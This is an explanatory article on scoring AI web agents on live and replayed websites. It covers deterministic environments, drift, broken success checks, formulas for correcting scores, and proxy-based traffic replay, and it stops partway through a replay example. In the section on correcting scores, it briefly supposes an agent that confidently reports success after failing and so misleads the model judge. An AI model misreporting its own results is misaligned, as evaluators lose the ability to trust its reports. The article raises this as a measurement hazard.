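# State determinism and ground-truth verification in live web environments for computer-use agents

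## What a web agent benchmark needs in order to score a run

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its ordinary interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling. A web agent is a computer-use agent that works in a browser. Researchers compare web agents with benchmarks, which consist of written tasks, the websites on which agents attempt them, and a success check for each task. The success check is a program or a judge that marks a finished run as pass or fail. The ground truth is the fact that determines whether the run should pass, such as whether a reservation now exists.

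Runs on live websites are hard to score because the sites change between visits. Prices change, search results reorder and designers rebuild pages, so two agents given the same task may face different problems, and a check that was once correct may become wrong. Benchmark builders therefore try to make the environment deterministic, which means that the same starting state and the same actions always give the same next state and the same page. The environment is everything the agent acts on during a run: the browser, pages, servers, accounts and clock.

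### One booking, step by step

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) has 112 tasks on 11 imitation websites, including an Airbnb look-alike called Staynb. In a typical task, a user wants to return to the last place they stayed in London with at least 4.5 stars, from 12 to 14 December. The agent has to book it and then send the landlord a message with a reminder of the earlier stay.

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation of the current page and picks an action, a program carries out that action in the browser, and the agent receives a new observation. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which an action can be as short as `click("169")`, where 169 is a number the framework has assigned to one button. For the London task, the agent might open the user's past trips, find the flat,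 check its rating, choose the dates, confirm, open the message thread, write to the landlord and declare itself finished. The trajectory is the record of these actions and pages. A screenshot taken too early shows a half-loaded page, so WebStep, the benchmark of ten self-hosted sites presented in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026), puts a short pause between actions.

When the agent opens the listing, the browser sends the site's server a request containing an address and usually a cookie, a short text that the server issued earlier and that now identifies the logged-in user. The server looks up the flat, its calendar and the user's account in a database and sends back a response, often an HTML document. The browser uses this to build the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of page elements. Scripts that arrive with the page then change the tree, request prices, reviews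 or advertisements, and may save values in browser storage, which persists on the user's machine from one page to the next. Two visits seldom produce identical requests. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) lists timestamps and session tokens among the parts that differ.

The state of the environment is all the stored facts that determine how it will respond next, including those in the server's database, cookies, browser storage, any half-filled form on the open page, and the clock. Imitation sites keep their state in different places. The replicas in *SentinelBench* (2026) each have a browser front end, a server and a database, whereas Garg and colleagues keep their sites' state in browser storage, where a tester can read it directly. On the real Airbnb, the record needed to score a run would be in a company database that outsiders can't open.

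An agent sees only part of a site's state. BrowserGym provides the DOM, a screenshot, a list of open tabs and the accessibility tree, a condensed version of the DOM originally meant for screen readers. Kar and colleagues give their agents only a screenshot and the page's address. None of these formats exposes the database, and even public information may be spread across pages. On WebStep's accommodation site, search results show nine attributes of a listing, and eight more appear only on the listing's own page. Viewing can also change the state; in *SentinelBench*, for example, viewing an email marks it as read. A check that compares the stored state before and after a run must allow for such harmless changes.

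### The formal picture

Researchers usually model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has sets of states *S*, actions *A* and observations *O*, a transition function *T* and a reward *R*. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) assume that *T* is deterministic, so that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Garg and colleagues make the same assumption. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as an initial state s₀ paired with an instruction *i*.

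Write ρ(s₀) for the probability of starting in state s₀, and π(aₜ | hₜ, i) for the probability that the agent picks action aₜ given the instruction and hₜ, everything it has seen and done so far. If each state always produces the same page, the probability of a particular run is

P(run) = ρ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ, i) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The reward, here the success check, then scores the run as 1 or 0. WebArena's reward takes the whole sequence of actions and states as input. It needs the actions because some tasks require only an answer, which is an action and may not change any site's database.

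Because a web server is itself a program, the randomness in *T* comes mostly from facts that the tester's description of the state omits. For example, another guest may have booked the flat a minute ago, an advertising auction may have ended differently, or midnight may have passed. A tester can remove the randomness by controlling those facts or isolating the site from them.

### Three separate requirements

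The word "reproducible" often covers three things: a fixed starting state (s₀), fixed transitions (the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, s′), and a check that reads the true outcome. A benchmark can have any of them without the others.

For the London task, a fixed start means a logged-in account with a suitable past stay, a flat that is free on the right nights, and no booking left over from the previous agent. If such a booking remains, the next agent finds the dates taken and fails a task it could have done, which is a false negative. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, guards against this with an initializer that first resets the application's data to a stored seed and adds the records the task needs, such as earlier orders or messages. It then launches the application and verifies the starting state before the agent takes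 control. *WebHarbor* (2026), which has booking tasks on a mirror of Airbnb, requires each reset to restore the seed database exactly and checks this byte by byte.

A site can respond differently to the same action even after its database is restored. If a script shuffles the search results, the same click opens a different flat. If the clock keeps running, "12 to 14 December" refers to this year when the run takes place in November, but to next year when it takes place at Christmas. Garg and colleagues therefore hold prices, availability, messages, dates and time zones constant. The imitation bank in *OS-Omni* treats 1 June 2026 as today in every run, so that a scheduled transfer never turns into a completed one. The database still has to be restored, because a deterministic site that starts from leftover data gives the same wrong result every time.

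None of this makes the check correct. BrowserGym's tutorial task asks for the year of Einstein's birth and passes any reply that contains "1879", which would include one saying he was *not* born in 1879. A more consequential example is WebStep, whose sites are fully deterministic and whose software records every relevant state. Chung and colleagues still count a run as successful if the agent reaches the right item with enough information but never performs the final action. They adopted this rule because some models reliably found the target and then stopped. The rule is defensible if the aim is to measure search, but it would let an agent pass the London task without booking a flat.

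To score a run correctly, a benchmark also needs instructions that have only one meaning. "The last place I stayed in London with 4.5+ stars" could mean the most recent London stay, which happens to have that rating, or the most recent London stay among those with that rating. These are different stays if the latest one has 4.3 stars. WebStep's generator avoids this ambiguity by populating each site so that exactly one item meets every condition. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, to make the success criteria explicit, the share of tasks that a GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

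### A fixed environment and a variable agent

Even when all three requirements are met, the factor π remains. A language model draws each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, but outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to server load. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and a different batch size changes the order of additions, which changes the rounding. The server would return the same outputs if it received the same complete set of requests, but a single user does not control the other requests, just as a tester does not control other users' requests to a live website.

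*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on coding tasks and found that an unchanged agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repetitions. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread. An agent's average score can also stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, scored 52.5% on each of two runs over the same 278 tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with about 24 going from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass.

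Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report a wider gap on OSWorld, where a GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. They then ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with arithmetic that does not depend on batch size. If agent and environment had both been deterministic, every run would have produced the same results, and each model's average success rate would have equalled the share of tasks it solved in all three runs. OpenCUA's average success rate was 25.9%, but it solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs, and the other two models showed similar gaps. Something besides token sampling still differed between runs, most likely the environment. Testers would still need repeated runs in a deterministic environment, but they could attribute the variation in results to the agent.

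### Stored traces, sites run by the tester, live sites

Existing benchmarks fall roughly into three kinds. The first uses stored traces, so the agent never touches a working site. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) paid people to carry out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and saved the page and the action at every step. At test time, the agent receives a saved page, the task and the correct earlier actions, and has to name the next element and what to do with it. A task passes only if every step matches the record. This kind of test is cheap to run and perfectly repeatable, but the agent's actions have no effect on a site, and the ground truth is one person's route. If that person found a London flat through past trips and the agent looks through old messages instead, the agent fails. Deng and colleagues acknowledge such false negatives. They also saved the network traffic, which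 could support some replay of the sites, an idea that goes back to the early benchmark World of Bits. Stored traces also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) re-examined 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated traces.

When the tester runs the sites, the agent's actions can have real effects. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena from working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system, packaged in containers that a tester can reset. They wrote 812 tasks with checks that can query the sites' databases. The agent may take any route, and placing an order leaves a record that a check can find. This approach covers fewer sites because a full replica of a modern website is hard to build. WebArena covers four main types of site, while Mind2Web has 137 sites. Replicas also omit some of the difficulties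 of real use. REAL's sites, for example, start with the user logged in and have no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Replicas can still be the only practical option. *OS-Omni* uses imitation applications for 180 of its 300 tasks because the originals depend on accounts, payments and live third-party data, or do not exist on every operating system.

Live benchmarks run the agent on real websites. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al., 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, and treats floating advertisements, pop-ups and constant updates as part of what an agent should cope with. Because it doesn't control the starting state or the transitions, only 22.3% of its tasks have a reference answer that He and colleagues consider stable even in the short term. People or a model therefore judge the runs from screenshots. *WebVoyager* also leaves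 out sites that require a login, which excludes the London booking because it needs an account with a history. Every successful test of that booking would also reserve a real flat and charge a real card. AssistantBench, another live benchmark, keeps a fixed ground truth by asking only questions whose answers do not change with time. As Xue and colleagues point out, this excludes tasks that need current information and tasks that require doing something rather than reporting an answer.

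## Why live pages make success checks unreliable

A change to a live site can alter the page the agent sees, make the task's stored reference answer outdated, or break the check itself, for example when a program looks for a booking number on a confirmation page that has moved. The damage depends largely on what caused the change and how often it recurs.

| Cause | When it changes | What it mainly breaks |
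|---|---|---|
| Advertising auctions, ranking of feeds and search results | Each load | The page the agent sees |
| Personalization, location, A/B tests | Each visitor | The page, and any reference answer that depends on a price or a ranking |
| Stock, prices, opening hours | Hours, sometimes minutes | The reference answer |
| Redesigns, removed features | Months | The check, and sometimes the task itself |
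| Bot defences | Irregularly, often in response to testing | The page, which the agent may never reach |

### From one load to the next

Websites often sell advertising space while a page loads. Scripts on the page request bids from several companies, and the winning advertisement arrives with its own images, scripts and trackers. Feeds and search results can also change order between loads, since many sites sort them by a score such as "best match" rather than by price or date. Scripts that draw random numbers or read the clock add more variation.

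Mughal, Bilal and Fatima (2026), in *Software Testing at the Network Layer*, measured how much the network traffic behind a page varies between loads. On 7 February 2026 they loaded two pages on each of 18 production websites, three times per page, from one home internet address in the United States. Each load began with no cookies or cached files, and a script scrolled down three screen heights to trigger content that loads late. A question page on a developer site made between 421 and 1,123 requests per load, while a forum page made 6 each time. Sites with heavy advertising varied most, and Mughal and colleagues think the timing of ad auctions is the likely cause of the question page's variation.

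These counts don't show whether an agent would have seen a different question or different answers, because the recordings contain only the headers of each request and response, not the main text. An agent that reads the text may be unaffected, but one that clicks on screen coordinates is at greater risk because a late advertisement can push a button down after the screenshot. The sample also leaves out some difficult sites, since five of the 30 candidates blocked the automated browser and six failed to finish loading within 90 seconds.

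Older measurements suggest that most sites are steadier than the question page. For *A comparison of web privacy protection techniques* (2017), Mazel, Garnier and Fukuda loaded each of the 1,000 most visited websites ten times. The relative standard error of the average number of requests (the uncertainty of that average as a share of its value) was below 1% for 99% of the sites. For Yahoo Japan, the most variable site in their preliminary tests, ten loads brought it below 5%, but the number of bytes received still varied so much that they gave up using that measure.

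Those percentages describe the average of ten loads, but an agent sees only one. Single loads vary about 3.2 times as much (√10), so a relative standard error of 1% means that a single load typically differs from the average by about 3%, and an error of 5% means a difference of about 16%. Most of the popular sites of 2017 were quite stable by this measure, and a few were not. Nobody has shown which group today's benchmark sites belong to.

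A page's content can also change while its number of requests stays steady. Mazel and colleagues cite work by Guha and colleagues, who reloaded pages and counted the distinct advertisements. The total rose quickly over the first ten reloads and then kept rising at a constant rate. A tester therefore can't collect every version of such a page by reloading it a few times before the benchmark starts.

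### From one visitor to the next

Sites also vary pages by visitor, so two agents can get different pages at the same moment. Personalization changes a page based on information about the visitor, such as cookies, past purchases or browser type. In an A/B test, a site shows different versions of a page to different groups of visitors and compares how the groups behave. The differences that result from either practice are hard to tell from ordinary noise.

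Hannak, Soeller and colleagues developed a way to separate personalization from noise in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a shop gives Safari users different prices from Firefox users. One search from each browser is not enough, because the results may differ if an item sold out, the requests reached different data centres, or the shop put the two visitors in different A/B groups. Hannak and colleagues therefore sent a third search from a control account set up like the Firefox one. Any difference between the two Firefox accounts must be noise, and any further difference between Firefox and Safari is personalization. The method needs many searches and yields only rates, so it can't show why one particular price differed.

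A study of ten retailers and six travel sites used the accounts and cookies of more than 300 real people, as well as invented accounts. It found some form of personalization on nine of the 16 sites. Orbitz and Cheaptickets offered members lower hotel prices. Expedia and Hotels.com ran A/B tests that steered some users towards more expensive hotels. Priceline's results depended on what a user had clicked on and bought before.

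The findings about individual sites are twelve years old, but each shows a way an agent benchmark can go wrong. If the task is to find the cheapest hotel, the correct answer may depend on whether the test account is a member. Two agents with identical accounts may be assigned to different A/B groups. On a site that behaves as Priceline did, one agent's bookings would change the next agent's search results even after the tester cancelled every booking, so the tester could no longer restore the starting state.

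Benchmark builders could adapt the control account by running two copies of the same agent at the same time with identical settings. The difference between their results would show how large a gap can arise when neither agent is better. Part of that gap would come from the agent's own randomness, so a fixed script of clicks would better isolate variation in the site.

Live pages also vary with the visitor's location. For *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people independently audit all 643 tasks of the live benchmark WebVoyager. The researchers note that ESPN shows or hides whole sports on its home page depending on the visitor's country, that Amazon changes language, and that European visitors often have to dismiss a cookie notice first. They also compared eleven published WebVoyager results and found the country where the agent ran for only three, two from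 India and one from the United States.

The type of network also affects what a page shows, though perhaps only slightly. For *The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019), Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues visited 5,000 popular sites at the same moment from a university, a home connection, an Amazon data centre and Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address. In almost all of the 75,000 sets of visits, the visits started within one second of each other, which rules out most changes over time. Apart from the poor results over Tor, they found no dramatic differences, but the data-centre visits consistently missed some third-party content and received fewer advertisements. An agent running in the cloud may therefore get a slightly cleaner page than a person at home.

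### Prices, stock and dates

A new price on a live page often changes the correct answer to a task, though a rotating advertisement rarely does. If a benchmark stores "£142 a night" as the answer and the hotel raises its rate at noon, an agent that reads the page correctly in the afternoon fails. An agent that repeats the old price from memory passes until the stored answer is updated.

*WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that works from screenshots, reports that in 13 of 100 public tasks from a live benchmark, the reference answer either no longer matched the site or used a different definition. One of these tasks involved global warming potential, which scientists calculate over either 20 or 100 years. That mismatch would remain even if the site never changed, so not all 13 were caused by outdated answers. The paper recommends storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot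 of the evidence. When an answer doesn't match, the screenshot lets a tester see whether the site changed or the original annotator misread it.

The correct answer to some tasks depends on the time of day. One WebVoyager task is to find locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now" but not open 24 hours. The answer at 10 a.m. differs from the answer at midnight, and testers in India and Texas may mean different times by "now". Akkil and colleagues rewrote the task to ask for locksmiths open at 10 a.m.

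More than 75 WebVoyager tasks name a date, often for a hotel stay or a flight in 2023 or 2024, which booking sites no longer sell. Evaluators therefore move the dates forward, but by different amounts. Agent-E's developers added eight months. *Back to Basics* (2026), which trains and tests a small web agent, moves the dates of 64 tasks forward by three years and keeps the day and month. Many other evaluators don't explain what they did.

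The choice of date can change what a task means, and it can make the task harder because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time. One WebVoyager task asks for a hotel in Paris for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024". If the year is changed to 2027, those dates run from Wednesday to Friday and no longer include a weekend. Akkil and colleagues define dates relative to the day of the run, such as a stay that begins 20 days ahead. This keeps the number of calendar clicks about the same, although prices and room availability still depend on the season.

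### Redesigns and expired tasks

Redesigns happen less often, but they can break a check permanently. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had broken because websites changed their layouts, addresses or functions. Many of the checks looked for a page element by its class, a label that developers attach to elements, or by its XPath, which describes the element's position in the page's tree. A redesign can change both without changing what users can do on the site, so a check can produce a false negative by failing an agent that completed the task.

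According to the same paper, the broken checks lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points on this section. The broken checks affected 13 of the 46 tasks, which is also 28%, so this is the largest loss they could cause. It would mean that the agent completed essentially all 13 tasks, and a weaker agent would have lost less.

Redesigns can also change the steps an agent has to take. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilds websites in the styles of different periods. Some of the older versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, or no table of contents for a long article. It uses rebuilt sites because live sites change slowly and unpredictably, so researchers cannot study one change at a time.

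Drift is change in a live site that puts a task, its reference answer or its check out of date. Two studies measured it using tasks from Mind2Web, published in 2023. WebCanvas, which adapted some of these tasks for live use, reported that 12% of its sample had expired within one year, a figure quoted in *WebForge* (2026). In 2025, Xue and colleagues found that 47% of the Mind2Web tasks they examined were invalid or outdated.

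At a steady 12% a year, about 23% of tasks would have expired after two years. Part of the difference between that and 47% probably comes from what each team counted. A recorded route goes out of date when a site moves a menu, but an agent that can choose its own route can still do the task. The 47% figure therefore matters most to benchmarks that compare an agent with the recorded steps, and it overstates the share of tasks that have become impossible.

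Questions about apparently stable facts also expire. WebWalkerQA gives an agent a starting address and asks a question whose answer lies deeper in the same site. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) excluded questions whose reference pages were inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence after an update, and scored its agents on the remaining 420. Self-hosted benchmarks can also lose tasks when data is unavailable. Kim and colleagues left out 23 of the 812 tasks in a version of WebArena because they could not download the Wikipedia data those tasks need.

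### Bot defences

Many websites try to detect automated browsers and either show them a CAPTCHA or refuse them access. The task may be valid for a human visitor, but the agent never reaches the page. In their 2019 crawls, Jueckstock and colleagues found CAPTCHAs on about 8% of pages from ordinary networks and about 12% over Tor. More recently, the sites needed for 16 of the 100 tasks in *WebFovea* were unreachable from the testers' network.

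Bot blocks concentrate on a few sites, so an average block rate is a poor guide to any one benchmark. In two full runs of WebVoyager for *Back to Basics*, 93% of the 86 attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting a bot check. On each of the other 14 sites, the figure was at most 2.4%. *Back to Basics* removed Cambridge Dictionary for every agent it compared. Under the same policy, it dropped nine sites, with 20 tasks in total, from Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark of 300 tasks. Removing whole sites rather than single runs prevents testers from excusing only a favoured agent's failures.

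Testing an agent can itself trigger a site's bot checks. The *Back to Basics* researchers noticed that these checks became more frequent as one IP address sent more requests, so on Online-Mind2Web they allowed only one run at a time on each site and waited two minutes between runs. Without such spacing, an agent tested late in the day might meet more CAPTCHAs than one tested in the morning, and an agent that takes many steps might trigger them through its own requests.

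Evaluators disagree about how to score a blocked run. The teams behind the agents Agent-E and Wilbur counted CAPTCHAs as failures, while most of the other WebVoyager results that Akkil and colleagues compared had no stated policy. In their own version of the benchmark, a person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the tester may repeat a run after an outage or a block, but not because the agent made a mistake or crashed.

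### What this does to a score

A short formula shows how these problems combine. Let *p* be the share of working tasks that the agent really completes. The false negative rate *b* is the share of successful runs that the check marks as failures, and the false positive rate *a* is the share of failed runs that it marks as successes. Let *d* be the share of tasks that are broken and always score as failures, because nobody can do them any more or their check can no longer pass.

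Only the working tasks, a share 1 − *d*, can add to the score. Among those, the check passes the real successes it recognizes, *p*(1 − *b*), and the failures it mistakes for successes, (1 − *p*)*a*. The observed score *q* is therefore

q = (1 − d) × [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose *p* = 0.70, *b* = 0.10, *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.10. These values are illustrative. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 are broken and 900 work. The agent completes 630 of the working tasks, and the check passes 567 of those runs. The agent fails the other 270, and the check wrongly passes about 14 of them. That makes about 581 passes, so an agent that completes 70% of the working tasks scores about 58%. Checking errors account for 5.5 points of the loss and broken tasks for about 6.5.

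Suppose two laboratories test equally good agents. One runs the benchmark soon after release, when 5% of the tasks are broken, and the other later, when 20% are. With the other values unchanged, the first agent scores 61.3% and the second 51.6%, a gap of nearly 10 points caused entirely by changes to the websites.

Errors also shrink real differences. Rearranging the formula gives

q = (1 − d) × [a + p(1 − a − b)]

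so each additional point of true success raises the score by (1 − *d*)(1 − *a* − *b*) points, which is 0.765 in the example. An agent that completes 80% of the working tasks would score 65.7%, only 7.7 points above the agent that completes 70%.

Published WebVoyager results show how much the handling of broken tasks can affect success rates. The table uses figures collected by Akkil and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows what each success rate would be if every removed task counted as a failure.

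| Agent | Tasks removed from 643 | Reported success | With removed tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | 81.4% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Agent-E with automatic validation | 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Browser Use leads Convergence by seven points in the reported results, but the lead disappears in the last column. Neither column gives a fair ranking. Counting an impossible task as a failure lowers an agent's score because of the state of the website, while removing a task that is only difficult inflates the score. Akkil and colleagues think many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use's developers removed were only difficult. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for instance by accepting a recipe with 4.5 stars when the original task required five.

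The scoring methods also differed. For Browser Use, people rechecked the runs that an automatic evaluator had marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it had marked as successful. This removes false negatives but leaves false positives. With the illustrative values above, the score on working tasks would rise from 64.5% to 71.5%, slightly above the agent's true success rate.

Later evaluations still don't agree on which tasks to keep. *RMSWeb* (2026) reports results on 588 WebVoyager tasks after excluding 55 that could not be fixed by changing their dates. *Back to Basics* keeps 536, dropping 48 tasks that earlier evaluations had treated as impossible, the 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks, and 16 tasks with outdated wording.

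### Correcting a score

If a tester knows *a*, *b* and *d*, the formula can be solved for the true success rate:

p = [q / (1 − d) − a] / (1 − a − b)

In the example, 0.5805 divided by 0.9 is 0.645. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.85 gives back 0.70. The result is only as accurate as the error rates used, and testers rarely know those well.

An unreliable check magnifies other errors in the estimate of *p*. In the example, an error of one point in *q* becomes an error of 1.3 points in *p*. If *a* and *b* were both 0.20, it would become about 1.7 points. As *a* + *b* approaches 1, the check passes good and bad runs at nearly the same rate, and no correction can recover *p*. A corrected value below 0 or above 1 indicates sampling error or wrong inputs.

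The judging model's error rates may also depend on the agent. An agent that confidently reports success after failing could mislead the model more often than one that admits failure. Suppose the confident agent completes 70% of the tasks and the model's false positive rate on its runs is 0.15, but the tester corrects its score with a rate of 0.05 measured on a different agent. Its observed score would be 60.8% and its corrected score 73.5%, which is 3.5 points higher than that of an equally good agent whose false positive rate really is 0.05.

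Broken tasks don't always fail. One version of the agent in *Back to Basics* scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after the researchers removed those they considered broken. The full-set score would have been 57.7% if every removed task had failed, but the language model used as a judge passed 17 of the 107. It may have been wrong about some of them, or some of the tasks may still have been possible. A tester who saw only the full score and assumed that all 107 had failed would correct it to 72.3%, about three points too high.

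A tester can also easily count the same problem twice. When a reference answer is out of date, an agent that gives the current answer fails the check even though it did the task. The tester can count this failure as a false negative, in *b*, or as a broken task, in *d*. If the tester measures *b* on a sample that includes such tasks and also subtracts them through *d*, the corrected score will be too high.

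Even a perfect correction applies only to the tasks that still work, which are not a random sample of the original benchmark. Tasks about bookings and flights expire sooner than tasks about settled facts, and they may be harder. On Akkil and colleagues' version of WebVoyager, OpenAI's Operator agent completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com. If a benchmark loses its booking tasks, an agent with similar results will seem to improve.

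Comparisons between agents are more reliable when the agents are tested on the same tasks in the same period. *RMSWeb* runs all its models within one time window for this reason. If two agents face the same broken tasks and the check makes the same errors on both, both scores fall by the same proportion and the better agent still scores higher on average. This doesn't correct for bot defences that block only one agent's network, and it doesn't make this year's scores comparable with last year's.

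## Recording a site's traffic and replaying it through a proxy

Most of the variation in a live page, such as a new advertisement or a higher price, arrives in server responses. A tester can therefore freeze much of a site without access to its code or database by saving the responses once and serving the saved copies in later runs, which is called replay. The usual tool is a proxy, a program that relays messages between the browser and the internet.

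### From recording to replay

The tester first makes the browser send all its traffic through the proxy. Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from a program, accepts the proxy's address as a setting. *WAREX* (2025), which uses a proxy to inject faults into benchmark sites, configures some of its agents this way.

Most sites encrypt their traffic, so a proxy that only forwarded it would record unreadable data. A browser also checks the certificate that confirms the server's identity, and drops the connection if no trusted authority has signed that certificate. mitmproxy, an open-source "man-in-the-middle" proxy, therefore acts as a certificate authority. It creates a certificate for each site as needed, and the tester adds mitmproxy to the authorities the browser trusts. The browser then has an encrypted connection to the proxy, which has a separate one to the real server. This lets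 the proxy read the traffic and save each request with its response.

Testers commonly store this traffic in a standard format, either WARC, which web archives use, or HAR, a log that browser developer tools can export. Either file can be incomplete even if the page looked right during recording. A browser keeps files from earlier visits and may request a file only if it has changed. If it hasn't, the server replies "304 Not Modified" without sending the file, so the recording lacks it. mitmproxy's *Features* describes a setting that removes the two request headers that prompt these replies.

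For replay, the tester cuts the internet connection and gives the agent its task. For each request the browser sends, the proxy looks for a matching recorded request and returns the stored response. The page's scripts run again, so menus open and forms accept text, unlike on the saved pages of a benchmark like Mind2Web.

Recorded responses sometimes need small changes before replay. For example, the browser would discard a login cookie that had expired since the recording. By default, mitmproxy shifts cookie expiry times and the dates in certain headers, so a cookie with an hour left at recording has an hour left at replay. This does not change dates in the page's text, and it does not control scripts that read the clock or draw random numbers.

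A recording may also contain several responses to the same request. Suppose a tester opened a shop's basket, added a kettle and opened the basket again. The recording has two pages for the same address, one with an empty basket and one with the kettle. According to mitmproxy's *Options*, the proxy uses each recorded response only once unless the tester changes a setting. An agent that opens the basket twice would therefore find a kettle in it the second time, even if it had never added one. If the tester allows reuse, the proxy keeps returning the same page, so the basket doesn't change even when the agent adds the kettle. The proxy doesn't track the basket's contents under either setting. If each response is used only once, the next page also depends on how many requests came before, so the tester has to restart the replay before every run.

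### When no recorded response matches

A cache miss occurs when the proxy finds no recorded response for a request made during replay. mitmproxy can forward the request to the live site, drop the connection, or return an empty response with a fixed status code such as 404. Other systems look for the nearest recorded request and return its response.

| Response to a miss | Effect on determinism | Main danger for the score |
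|---|---|---|
| Error or dropped connection | The run stays repeatable | A sensible action fails, which can produce a false negative |
| Nearest recorded match | The run stays repeatable if the matching rules and the store don't change | The agent receives a page that belongs to a different request |
| Live fetch | Determinism is lost | Old and new content mix, and a click may place a real order |

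By default, mitmproxy fetches a response from the live site when the recording has no match for a request. If a tester keeps that setting and forgets to cut the network, any gap in the recording makes the run partly live, and nothing on the page shows it. Even a recording with many gaps will seem complete. Saving each live response for later runs only partly solves the problem, because the first agent would get live pages and the second would get the copies saved during the first agent's run.

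Returning the nearest recorded match can mislead an agent. If the agent searches for hotels in Leeds and the store holds only a search for London, the proxy may return London's hotels, causing the agent to report the wrong price through no fault of its own. Returning an error is less realistic, but the proxy logs it clearly, so a tester can count the runs in which the agent made a request that wasn't recorded. An error is usually safer for a page's main content. A missing response to an analytics script matters much less, so a made-up reply will do.

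### Reading the reward from the traffic

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) used this technique early in the development of web agents. Crowd workers wrote tasks and demonstrated them on real websites, and the researchers saved the HTTP traffic to create what they called an offline approximation of each site. For flight-booking sites, a man-in-the-middle proxy replayed the saved responses.

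The recorded traffic also supplied the reward. When a user submits an airline's search form, the browser sends a request that lists each field and its value, for example `from=SFO`, `to=BOS` and `depart=2017-03-04`. The proxy intercepts this request, so the airline's server doesn't have to run the search. The environment can then compare the agent's values with those in the recorded demonstration and base the reward on how well they match. An agent may fill in the fields in any order, and may type the date or pick it from a calendar, because only the submitted values count.

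The same idea could extend to actions that replay can't carry out. In the London booking task from *REAL*, the final click would send a request that names the flat and the dates. A proxy could score those values and discard the request, so no landlord would receive a booking. The score would cover only what the agent requested, though, and a real server might have refused the request because the dates were taken or the card had expired.

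This kind of comparison has to ignore fields that the site adds itself, such as a session token that changes on every visit. The same problem arises with every request during replay.

### Deciding that two requests are the same

HackerNoon's *Harmageddon is cancelled*, a post about replay in software testing, gives the example of an address that contains a `request-id`. The browser creates a new ID each time, so the replayed address never matches the recorded one. Other sites put a user's identifier in the middle of the address. Playwright's replay function for HAR files requires the address and the method to match exactly. The method is the type of request, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for sending data. For POST requests, Playwright also requires an identical body, the part that carries the data. It compares headers only to choose among several matches.

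A looser comparison can cause the opposite error. In a forum thread titled *Server replay with POST*, a mitmproxy user describes recording several POST requests to one address, with different bodies and different responses. When mitmproxy compared the bodies, it found no match for the new requests. When the user set mitmproxy to ignore the bodies, it answered every request with the first response in the file.

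A normalisation function *n* makes the trade-off precise. It reduces a request *r* to a signature *n(r)*, and the proxy returns the response stored for a recorded request *r′* if

n(r) = n(r′)

Ideally, two requests have the same signature exactly when the server would have given them interchangeable responses. If *n* keeps too much detail, the proxy fails to find responses it has recorded. If *n* removes too much, requests that need different responses receive the same one. Testers notice the first error quickly because pages break, but the second can go unnoticed because every page looks normal.

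Weblica-Cache, a collection of replayable sites that Kar and colleagues at Apple published in May 2026, uses normalised signatures. Its rules remove changing values from addresses, headers and POST bodies, and many of the rules apply to only one site. When a strict comparison finds nothing, the system tries progressively looser ones. Writing such rules by hand would require someone to study each site's traffic, so Kar and colleagues automated the work:

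1. An agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B attempts a task on the live site while the system records all traffic, with every parameter intact.
2. The system plays the session back and lists the cache misses.
3. It compares each missed request with similar recorded ones to find the parameters that changed between visits.
4. From these reports it generates rules for the site, along with artificial responses for inessential services such as analytics.
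5. It plays the session back again with the network completely cut off.

Isolation matters in the last step because an open connection would let the live site answer any request the rules failed to match.

A made-up hotel search shows how the rules work. Suppose the browser sends this request during recording in May:

```
GET hotel.example/search?city=London&checkin=2026-12-12&nights=2&_t=1778500000123&sid=a91f
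```

During playback in December, the same click produces this one:
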